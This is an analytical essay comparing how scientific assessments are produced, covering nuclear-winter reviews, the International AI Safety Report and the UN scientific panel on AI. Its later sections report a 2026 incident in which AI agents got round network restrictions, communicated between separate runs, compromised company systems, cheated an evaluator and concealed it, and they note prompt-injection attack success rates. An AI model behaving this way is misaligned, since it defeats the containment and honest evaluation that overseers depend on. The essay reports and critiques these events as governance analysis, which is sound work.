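The committee described four possible wars, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their entire arsenals, when about half was more likely. But it did no modelling and did not connect any of the four wars to an outcome, so the report gives no estimate of cooling. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was not part of its task.

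The National Academies found that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is relatively large for fires, smoke and how people would behave afterwards. Their main recommendation was a series of model intercomparisons, in which several teams run the same case through different models to find out why the results differ, as climate scientists have done for decades. An intercomparison would be the most direct way to settle the argument between Mills and Reisner, although the models could agree and still represent a burning city incorrectly.

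The 2025 committee in effect did what the 1985 reviewers had recommended, and it could be misunderstood in the way the earlier committee feared. Ross (2025) covered its report under the headline "How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided". A government looking for a reason to do nothing could quote that headline, even though the report says that large fires could disrupt the climate and food supplies.

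### The UN panel

The UN is now conducting its first study of the subject since 1988. Scientists advising the members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons recommended a new global study in 2023, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). In December 2024, the General Assembly created a panel to carry out the study. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. In *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will took the opposition of some nuclear powers as proof that they wanted to hide the facts. Those states may also have expected a panel with these origins to favour the ban.

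The UN Secretary-General appointed 21 experts, who serve as individuals, from government nominations and a public call. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes a much wider scope than either American committee had, including radiation, farming, public health and the world economy, over periods from days to decades.

At its first meeting, in September 2025, the panel chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, as a deputy chair. According to The Japan Times, he told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". His experience is valuable to the panel, but no earlier assessment had reached that conclusion and this one had barely begun, so critics can now quote him to dismiss the final report.

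The panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, during a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and met again in Geneva in September. In November Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that works on disarmament, wrote in *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) that the assessment was still under way. The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

### Why the ozone warning fared better

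Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of government interest mainly to the end of the Cold War. They add that the proposed remedies were impractical, that scientists had mixed research with politics, and that the uncertainties were hard to resolve. The end of the Cold War explains why the subject still got little attention in the 1990s, but not why interest first declined. By their own count, publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall came down.

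The impracticality of the remedy seems more important. In 1987 a minister who accepted the ozone science could vote for a practical limit on CFCs. Sagan's remedy for nuclear winter was to cut the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size, which neither superpower was likely to do on the basis of a calculation of how smoke would affect the climate.

Governments could also accept the science and keep their policies, because nothing obliged them to act on it. US officials evidently took the danger seriously. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to report on the subject, and in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defence Secretary Weinberger (1985) did not deny the danger. He argued that it only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which he believed deterrence already did. President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according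 to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2022). In 1988 an internal study by several US agencies projected severe disruption of food production and distribution.

The ozone scientists could also settle disputes by measuring the ozone layer, but nobody has measured the smoke from a city burning after a modern nuclear attack. The National Research Council considered volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts as substitutes and found them of little use, partly because their effects depend more on dust than on soot.

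The nearest thing to a public test of nuclear winter came in 1991. That January, Sagan and others warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait could disrupt the climate of southern Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, but the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere and the cooling was limited to the region. The failed prediction didn't refute nuclear winter, because oil wells burn much less intensely than a firestorm, but it came from the theory's best-known advocate.

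In the abstract for *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, a CISAC lecture in October 2026, Toon wrote that hunger and social collapse might kill ten times as many people as the explosions, but that these deaths are hard to predict. He listed uncertainties including fuel, smoke production and rain, all of which the National Research Council had identified in 1985.

Some of these uncertainties would probably be smaller if anyone had been responsible for reducing them. The ozone panels report regularly, so a weak estimate in one report becomes a research question for the next. The Council described its 1985 report as interim, but the National Academies did not publish another full assessment for forty years.

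## How the International AI Safety Report is produced

The International AI Safety Report comes out far more often than the nuclear winter assessments did. An interim version, two full editions and two shorter updates appeared between May 2024 and February 2026. This pace is possible partly because one person has the final say over the whole text.

### The rules

Three months after the Bletchley Park summit, Britain published the procedure for the report it had commissioned there. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out these steps:

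1. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. Each country that attended the summit nominates a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, as does the UN.
3. The panel meets at least twice, with the chair presiding, to comment on drafts.
4. A secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the changes.
5. The chair and secretariat look for wording that the whole panel can accept. If they fail, the chair decides.
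6. The panel receives a near-final version. Any member who still disagrees may have a differing view printed in a footnote or appendix.

These rules give the chair more power than anyone in the IPCC has. Governments cannot rewrite the outline or strike out a sentence, so a finding that embarrasses one of them needs only the chair's support to stay in the report. But there are also fewer checks on a mistake that the chair and the writers share. The chair presides over the meetings where panel members criticise the draft, and then settles any dispute. The rules include no equivalent of the IPCC's review editors.

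The steps formally applied only to the interim report and the first full edition, and the government said it should review them before any further report. The change log on the web page that lists the steps, the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), includes a new list of panel members but no new rules up to July 2025. The second edition therefore seems to have relied on rules written for the earlier reports.

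### Writers and secretariat

Writers do not need a government's nomination. The chair chooses them and is asked only to include people from a range of backgrounds and fields. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists 33 writers, almost all of them at institutions in Europe or North America. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Unlike the IPCC, the AI report has no rule about including authors from developing countries. Most of its geographical breadth comes from the panel, whose members comment on the text but do not write it.

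The writers and advisers hold a range of views about AI. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, has argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Another writer, Tom Davidson, has studied how AI might suddenly speed up its own development. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears AI could cause human extinction, and Kapoor's frequent co-author Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. When people with such different views accept the same finding, their agreement is better evidence for it than agreement among people who think alike.

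The secretariat is based in the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and also includes staff from Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works, so employees of the report's sponsor and colleagues of its chair handle the comments on the draft. Bengio has written that the British government agreed to the scientists' "complete independence", and the rules give the government no veto. However, the published volumes contain no earlier drafts, so readers cannot check for changes the way readers of the US climate programme's reports could.

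### Five publications in 21 months

All five publications cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks:

| Publication | Date | Experts | Subject | Companies named as reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards | None |
| First edition | January 2025 | 96 | The same, in more depth | 14 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | No total given | New capabilities and their implications for risk | None |
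| Second Key Update | November 2025 | No total given | Safeguards and risk management | None |
| Second edition | February 2026 | Over 100 | "Emerging risks" from the most advanced AI | 18 |

The team wrote the interim report in a hurry, and its chair openly acknowledged the resulting shortcomings. In a note at the end of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) listed improvements for the next version. He wanted it to draw on more research, be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were, and give fuller coverage to the environment and the "AI divide" between people who can benefit from the technology and people who cannot.

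Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's panel member worked for Sony. This meant losing expertise, since companies do much of the research on AI and know the most about their own systems. Few other outside groups took part. The interim report acknowledges comments from five organisations, all British, including the government's own AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

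The reviewers of the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) included 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations. That edition has passages on gaps in the evidence, and the second edition includes such passages in each section, alongside the problems policymakers face.

The second edition also dropped several subjects covered in the first, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues explain that they wanted to focus on risks at the frontier of AI, where the science is least certain, and to complement the UN AI Panel. (Bengio now also co-chairs that panel, Xinhua reported.) The report discloses both the omission and the reason for it in its opening pages, which is more than the IPCC does when topics disappear from an outline. However, neither the report nor the panel covers military AI. The first edition excluded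 autonomous weapons because other forums dealt with them, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses.

The two updates exist because annual publication proved too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl promised timely evidence that would keep to the report's high standards. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported, for example, that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in more than 100 subjects, had risen from under 5% in early 2024 to about 26% by August 2025.

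Judging by the printed acknowledgements, the updates went through a lighter review than the full editions. Apart from the panel and the senior advisers, the first update lists five people who commented, and the second update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report*) lists three. The second full edition names well over a hundred people and organisations. A minister who uses the updates to get the newest evidence is therefore relying on work that fewer critics have seen.

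### Who reads the drafts

The second edition went through two stages of review. Specialists outside the writing team first read early drafts on their subjects. The writers then combined the chapters into a single draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The first stage is a sensible safeguard against errors like the one about the Himalayan glaciers.

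According to Bengio and colleagues, the report's writers consider reviewers' feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate". They do not commit to responding to it. The report names the reviewers but does not publish their comments or any replies, so its readers, unlike the IPCC's, cannot find out what happened to an objection.

The 18 companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, all of which sell the systems under assessment. The first edition lists the Chinese developer Zhipu among its reviewers but not OpenAI, and the second edition lists no Chinese company. The companies could comment on the text but had no power over it, and readers cannot tell whether their comments changed anything.

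Thirty civil society organisations reviewed the second edition, but that count overstates how many outsiders tested the draft. Five of them also employed one of the edition's writers: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. Another, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's software industry. A writer's colleague can still be a useful critic, and experts in a young field tend to know one another.

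The 2024 rules call for openness about the interests of everyone who contributes. The volumes meet this only in part. They give the employers of the writers and senior advisers but do not state any research funding, investments or consulting work. The second edition also thanks 71 "informal reviewers" by name alone, so it does not disclose that one of them, James Manyika, is a senior executive at Google.

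### One dissenter in three editions

The interim report's page for differing views contains a dissent from only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. He objected to the negative tone, arguing that policymakers might take less notice of the report if readers concluded that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the flow of information, along with the regulations that might limit the harm. He called the lack of attention to human rights assessments "a significant omission".

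In half a page, Seoighe objected to the interim report's emphasis and scope but did not dispute any of its findings. The report includes no direct reply, although Bengio wrote in a note two pages earlier that balance had been especially important to him.

The first full edition added a statement that AI usually helps people and organisations to be more effective. This would have answered part of Seoighe's complaint about tone, though nothing in the edition connects it to the change. The second edition went against his other point by narrowing its scope and leaving wider concerns such as human rights largely to others. Seoighe was no longer on the panel by then.

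Neither full edition lists a page of differing views in its contents. The rules also allow dissent in footnotes, but neither edition's account of how it was produced mentions any. The chair may have resolved every objection, or members who still disagreed may have preferred not to say so in public, and an outsider cannot tell which.

The right to dissent is also limited to panel members. Writers and senior advisers have no such right under the rules, even though they are the people most likely to know if a chapter is wrong. Instead, the editions describe disagreement collectively. In 2024 and 2025, the contributors said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings but different views on how fast AI would improve, how severe the risks might become and whether current safeguards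 would be enough.

The International AI Safety Report states that experts disagree, which is better than the false unity of the geneticists who advised on radiation in 1956. But it does not state how many experts hold each view. The wording would be the same whether two of a hundred contributors expected AI to plateau or fifty did.

### Research by the companies under assessment

Because so much AI research appears outside journals, the 2024 rules allow high-quality unreviewed sources. The first edition lists signs of quality, such as a clear description of methods, an honest account of limitations and a fair discussion of possible objections. It also lists influence within the scientific community, which is a weaker test, since a company's fame can make its announcements influential.

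The second edition marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for such a company. The asterisk appears beside the reference number in the text as well as in the reference list, so readers can see which claims depend on industry research as they read them. The IPCC's old label for unreviewed sources appeared only in the reference list.

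However, the marking is not fully reliable. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's AI models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. The paper on AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, has none either. The rule also doesn't cover university studies that a company paid for. An asterisk is a good reason to ask about a source's interests, but a source without one may have them too.

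The asterisks are also missing from the parts that busy people read. In the second update, Bengio and colleagues report that attacks that hide instructions in an AI system's input to get round its safeguards still succeeded about half the time when attackers were allowed ten attempts. The chart in the main text attributes the figures to AI developers and marks both references with asterisks. The list of highlights at the front introduces the result only with "tests show".

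The asterisk that marks industry sources in the report does not show whether a claim serves the company's interests. In 2025, three leading developers reported that they could not rule out their new models helping people make biological weapons, so they had added safeguards. Calling a product dangerous does little for sales, which makes the admission more believable than a claim of safety would be, but it might also advertise how powerful the product is. Outside tests would settle the question better than reasoning about the companies' motives.

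The most awkward company evidence arrived after the writers had finished the first edition, which was due out in January 2025. They had stopped taking in evidence on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning.

Bengio addressed this in a signed note near the front. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He said readers should interpret all the edition's risk assessments with the new results in mind, but that nobody outside the company yet had information on o3's real-world performance.

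The note was a sound solution. Leaving the results out would have made the edition misleading from the day it appeared, and adding them to the chapters would have presented a company's announcement as assessed research. Because the note was separate and carried the chair's name, readers could see that it was one scientist's reading of very recent evidence. The note also shows how much the procedure depends on the chair's judgement. No rule requires the same treatment for an equally late result that seems to lower the risk, although such a result would deserve it.

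### Words for certainty

The second edition's glossary defines well over a hundred terms, but none for degrees of certainty. It defines risk as a combination of probability and severity but gives no scale for either. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". A reader used to IPCC reports would take "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, but the edition doesn't specify whether that is the intended meaning.

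Headline findings can depend heavily on undefined words. In October 2025, the first update said that AI could complete programming tasks that would take a person over two hours. Four months later, the second edition said that AI could "reliably" complete tasks of about half an hour. The first figure was for tasks on which the best systems succeeded half the time, and the second was for tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time. Both publications give these percentages in the main text, but someone comparing only the summaries could wrongly conclude that AI had got worse.

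The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence in words instead of rating it on a scale. Each section has a passage on what researchers do not know, and the report often names the kind of study behind a claim. For example, it calls the evidence on whether AI makes people more productive inconclusive. It cites many studies that found a benefit, and one in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it had slowed them down by 19%. An official learns more from this than from "medium confidence". But descriptions are hard to compare across chapters, and nobody can check later whether they were right.

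The numerical forecasts in the second edition can be checked. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would correctly answer 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics questions. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general, was 8%.

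Printing both figures was the right choice, because an average of 14% would have hidden that the AI experts were more than twice as worried as the forecasters with the best records. Readers can decide which kind of expertise to trust, and in a few years anyone can see which group was closer.

The edition also contains four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed with the report's team:

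| Scenario | What AI is like in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Aircraft speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | The doubling of computing power every two years |
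| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | The falling cost of reading DNA |

Like the Ozone Trends Panel, the team went beyond reviewing existing research, in its case by including scenarios and forecasts. The scenarios are short and easy to tell apart, unlike the complicated IPCC storylines that Sarkki and colleagues described. A government that uses them has to plan for more than one future. But the OECD gave them no probabilities and called all four plausible, so an official could reasonably treat them as equally likely, or settle on the middle two because they look moderate. The scenarios also range from no progress to machines as capable as people, so the set as a whole can hardly turn out to be wrong.

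Some evidence on these scenarios is nevertheless already available. The second edition reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, based on measurements by the evaluation organisation METR. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, public models could complete half of the tasks in a newer, harder set that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The OECD's first scenario begins with progress stalling at the end of 2025. That did not happen, though progress could still stall before 2030.

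The plainest statements in the edition may date fastest, because they include no warning that they might change. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. By September, the UN AI Panel had concluded that the key risk factors had come together that year. The earlier statement may have been a fair summary of the evidence available up to December 2025, but a confidence rating would have shown readers how easily new evidence might overturn it.

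### What it means for a government to back the report

Governments nominate the members of a panel that comments on the AI report, but they do not approve, adopt or accept the report in the IPCC's senses of those terms. According to the official press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the panel "backed" the second edition, but the edition describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only".

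Some panel members are university researchers and others are government officials in ministries, so their comments differ in political weight. Governments may still welcome being associated with the report. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) introduces the edition to Australian readers, names the country's panel member and lists the Australian organisations that reviewed it. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords. None of this commits a government to the report's contents, so a minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that the government never agreed to it.

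A disclaimer at the front of each edition makes it even less clear whose views the report represents. The interim report's disclaimer states that it "does not represent the views of the Chair", the writers or any government. This was odd because the chair controls the report's wording, and by November 2025 the text had changed to "does not necessarily represent". Nobody is bound to defend the AI report, except perhaps Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for it.

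The second edition had nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The edition's opening pages describe these as "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is easy to misread as more than 30 countries. The earlier editions and the November 2025 update each had 30 countries.

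The second edition lists no American panel member, although Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim report and the first edition. When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the final version. He said American officials had commented on earlier drafts.

The 2024 rules contain no provision on signing. In practice, a government shows its support by leaving its name on the list of panel members, and it can withdraw that support without explanation. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. Officials may have objected to the report's content or been following President Trump's general policy of withdrawing from international bodies.

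The rules allowed the United States to publish a dissent. If it had, readers would know which findings the government disputed, and other scientists could judge its reasons. The only trace of this disagreement, the most important in the report's history, is that the United States is missing from a list of countries, whereas Seoighe's complaint about tone is still on the record two years later.

The American refusal barely weakens the second edition as a guide to the science. Many of its writers and advisers work at American universities, and most of the leading American AI companies reviewed the draft. China's nominee, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, stayed on the panel. But the refusal makes the report less useful politically, because most of the companies developing the most advanced AI are based in the United States, and other governments can no longer assume that American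 officials start from the same account of the risks.

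## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United States also opposed the UN AI Panel, but in the General Assembly it had one vote among 193 and lost. The panel has a firmer mandate than the International AI Safety Report because the Assembly created it and appointed its members. But it has had much less time to work out its methods. The members wrote their first report in three months and released their first brief before the UN's editors had finished with it.

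### Mandate and members

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, and governments accepted it in a 2024 agreement on digital technology. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, set the panel's rules that August. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Their annual reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

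Anyone could apply to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and its *FAQ* reports over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries in about five weeks. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, giving "due consideration" to government nominees, and no more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation. The selection criteria were public, but the FAQ does not explain how officials chose among the many applicants who must have met them. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two members who work for technology companies, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft.

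The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote. When the list of members came up in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, strongly objected to the panel's creation. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 countries did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

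The panel has wide support as an institution, but the vote took place before it had published anything, so governments that voted for the members have not thereby agreed to their conclusions. Two of the 40 members are scientists from the United States, despite American opposition.

The resolution contains very little about how the panel should work. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance, while richer countries rejected any means of government influence. The two sides settled on a vague text and left the rules to the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, whereas at the IPCC governments decide the rules together.

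### The July 2026 report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting that receives its reports. The panel says it prepared the report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It presents the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which was still to come, and does not mention any outside reviewers. Even the interim International AI Safety Report, which its chair thought was rushed, took six months and went to an advisory panel for comment.

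Some of the haste is visible in the reference list, which has 386 entries and includes one study of machine translation three times. Two entries on African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one of them must be wrong. An outside reader could easily catch such mistakes before publication, though they do not make a finding false.

In its preliminary report, the panel acknowledges gaps in the research and lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. For example, nobody can say whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. The panel also says the risk of terrorists using AI to cause a pandemic is poorly understood.

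The report is less informative about how sure the panel is of its warnings. Its summary says that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean any probability above zero, and the summary gives no scale for interpreting it.

A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the panel criticises AI companies for testing their own products and then relies on the companies' evidence. One of their examples, an estimate of how fast AI's capacity for long tasks is growing, is weak because it comes from METR, which does not develop AI models. But the panel does cite company publications, and its reference list does not mark them, whereas the International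 AI Safety Report tries to mark such sources.

### What the 40 members agreed to

According to its disclaimer, the report represents a "broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The next sentence describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

The panel probably needed a clause of this kind. Suppose a report makes 100 points and each member has a 99% chance of accepting each one. If those chances are independent, a member has a 37% chance of accepting all 100, so about 15 of the 40 members could sign the whole report. A rule requiring full agreement would have forced the panel to cut every point that any member doubted.

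Because the disclaimer covers every finding equally, readers cannot tell how many members support a particular one. For example, the report says that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous AI are lacking. All 40 members may believe this, or only 25. Any member could also disown the statement later without contradicting the disclaimer.

Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of smoothing over its disagreements, although the panel describes its task as documenting them. They misquote the clause as saying that no member "endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 had rejected something. Their complaint is still a good one, because the report has no page for differing views and the resolution gives members no right to one. The report could state how many members supported each main finding in a few lines, without naming anyone.

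### Independence from governments

Governments do not approve the panel's findings, which the FAQ says are "not subject to UN review or approval". Members have promised not to take instructions from any government. Governments can question the co-chairs when they brief the General Assembly, up to twice a year, but cannot change the text.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a middle course while governments were still negotiating, in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. Readers would then have seen any objections beside the scientists' words, but the resolution does not provide for such a council.

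Governments can still put pressure on the panel in other ways. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027, halfway through the members' three-year appointments. The panel also says it is ready to take on tasks set by member states. The ozone panels also take their questions from governments, but the Montreal Protocol guarantees that they will continue, and the UN AI Panel has no such guarantee.

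The UN itself may also influence the panel. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and responsibility in this field. The head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, nevertheless coordinates the secretariat. Nine staff from UN bodies served as rapporteurs for the July report, and three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft it. To protect the panel's independence, those three answer to the panel on substance.

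The report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI companies, governments and scientists. This comes close to a recommendation, which the panel is not supposed to make, and it favours the organisation that supplied the staff. The suggestion may still be sensible, and nothing indicates that UN staff proposed it.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI tested whether the panel could respond to an event both quickly and carefully. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page that introduces the brief, summarises the event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to be separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's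 systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.

The brief appeared on 21 September, about two months after the incident ended. It relies on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and earlier research. METR's investigation is especially valuable because both companies had reputations to protect.

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version". Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that this was done to have it ready for the world leaders gathering in New York that week. The UN often uses this label for documents it has not finished editing, so it does not mean that nobody checked the science. But neither the web page nor the press release mentions any review by outside experts.

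The panel has promised to post updated versions of the brief and keep the earlier ones listed, so readers will be able to see what changed. They could not do this when the IPCC left its glacier error online without a warning. But corrections reach fewer people, and the leaders in New York, who received the least-checked version, are unlikely to look for the next one.

The topic was also a surprise. The panel's July list of possible subjects for briefs included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control. The panel had kept the option of responding to events, and an incident this serious was a reasonable choice. But it has not published a method for choosing topics, so critics can attribute this choice to the interests of its best-known members.

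### Observation and projection

The brief separates what happened in 2026 from what might happen with more capable agents. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The brief reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, that others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists.

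This is good practice for an unprecedented event. It resembles the IPCC's 2021 decision to stop giving a probability for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation. Readers can accept the brief's account of the incident and still reject its concerns about the future.

The press release blurs the distinction by saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a general claim about AI that goes well beyond one company's failure to contain its agents. Xinhua put the claim in its headline and left out the statement that the panel does not predict severe loss of control. Similarly, in 2007 people repeated the IPCC's 59-centimetre figure for sea-level rise without the sentence that qualified it.

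A subtler problem is that the brief interprets the agents' behaviour as well as describing it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) point to a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of going unrewarded to benefit the group. The brief says that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds, but "willingly" describes a motive, which nobody observed.

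Tucker and his co-authors go further and argue that the incident was a failure of corporate oversight that the panel has presented as a technical fault in the AI. The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI could have neglected basic security and also trained agents that broke their instructions, and both claims are in the press release. The objection is stronger as a criticism of emphasis, because the panel calls the security lapses the "immediate lesson" but describes the agents' own goals as the more serious concern. A regulator deciding whether to require better security or different training methods would want to know how much each problem contributed, and a single incident cannot show that.

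### Donors and conflicts of interest

The resolution gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the UN to provide staff from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The July report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund built on technology wealth, and says that the panel could not have done its work without them. It does not state the amounts, any conditions, or who gave money and who gave help in kind.

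Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, so the UN should have a declaration from each of the 40 members. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these declarations, and in July Tucker and colleagues complained that the report contained none. Publication is practical, since the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* provides a downloadable declaration for every member of the EU's own panel of AI experts. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but it at least has a committee to judge difficult cases.

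The dispute intensified four days after the brief came out, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. That word could cover anything from an interest a member had properly declared to one that affected the panel's conclusions.

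It is also hard to say which way such ties would push the panel. Somebody with money in OpenAI would presumably want a mild account of the breach, yet the panel said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Some people who have funded AI companies also pay for research on AI catastrophes, however, and might welcome an alarming account. The allegation is therefore a good reason to publish the declarations, but not to adjust the findings in either direction.

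The critics have connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both connections are disclosed below the July article, so readers can take them into account, but they cannot do the same for the connections of the panel's members.

### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

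A minister who reads similar warnings from the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report might conclude that two separate groups of experts had reached the same view. Their lists of contributors show that the groups are only partly separate:

| Person | Role in the UN AI Panel | Role in the International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-chair | Chair of every edition |
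| Teresa Ludermir | Member | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Member | Senior adviser, 2025 and 2026 |
| Hoda Heidari | Member | Writer, 2025 |
| Balaraman Ravindran | Member | India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, 2025 |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Coordinator of the secretariat | The UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, 2025 |

At least five of the 40 members have therefore worked on the other report, and one of them leads both. Other connections are looser. For example, Qinghua Lu, an Australian member who spoke for the panel in its press release, co-wrote a paper on human oversight of AI with Liming Zhu, Australia's nominee to the 2026 edition.

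The panel also cites the other report, the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, for the warning that clear evidence may come too late for policymakers, so repeating the warning adds little to what the first group had already said. Both reports also rely on METR's measurements of how quickly AI is learning to complete longer software tasks, so an error in those measurements would affect both.

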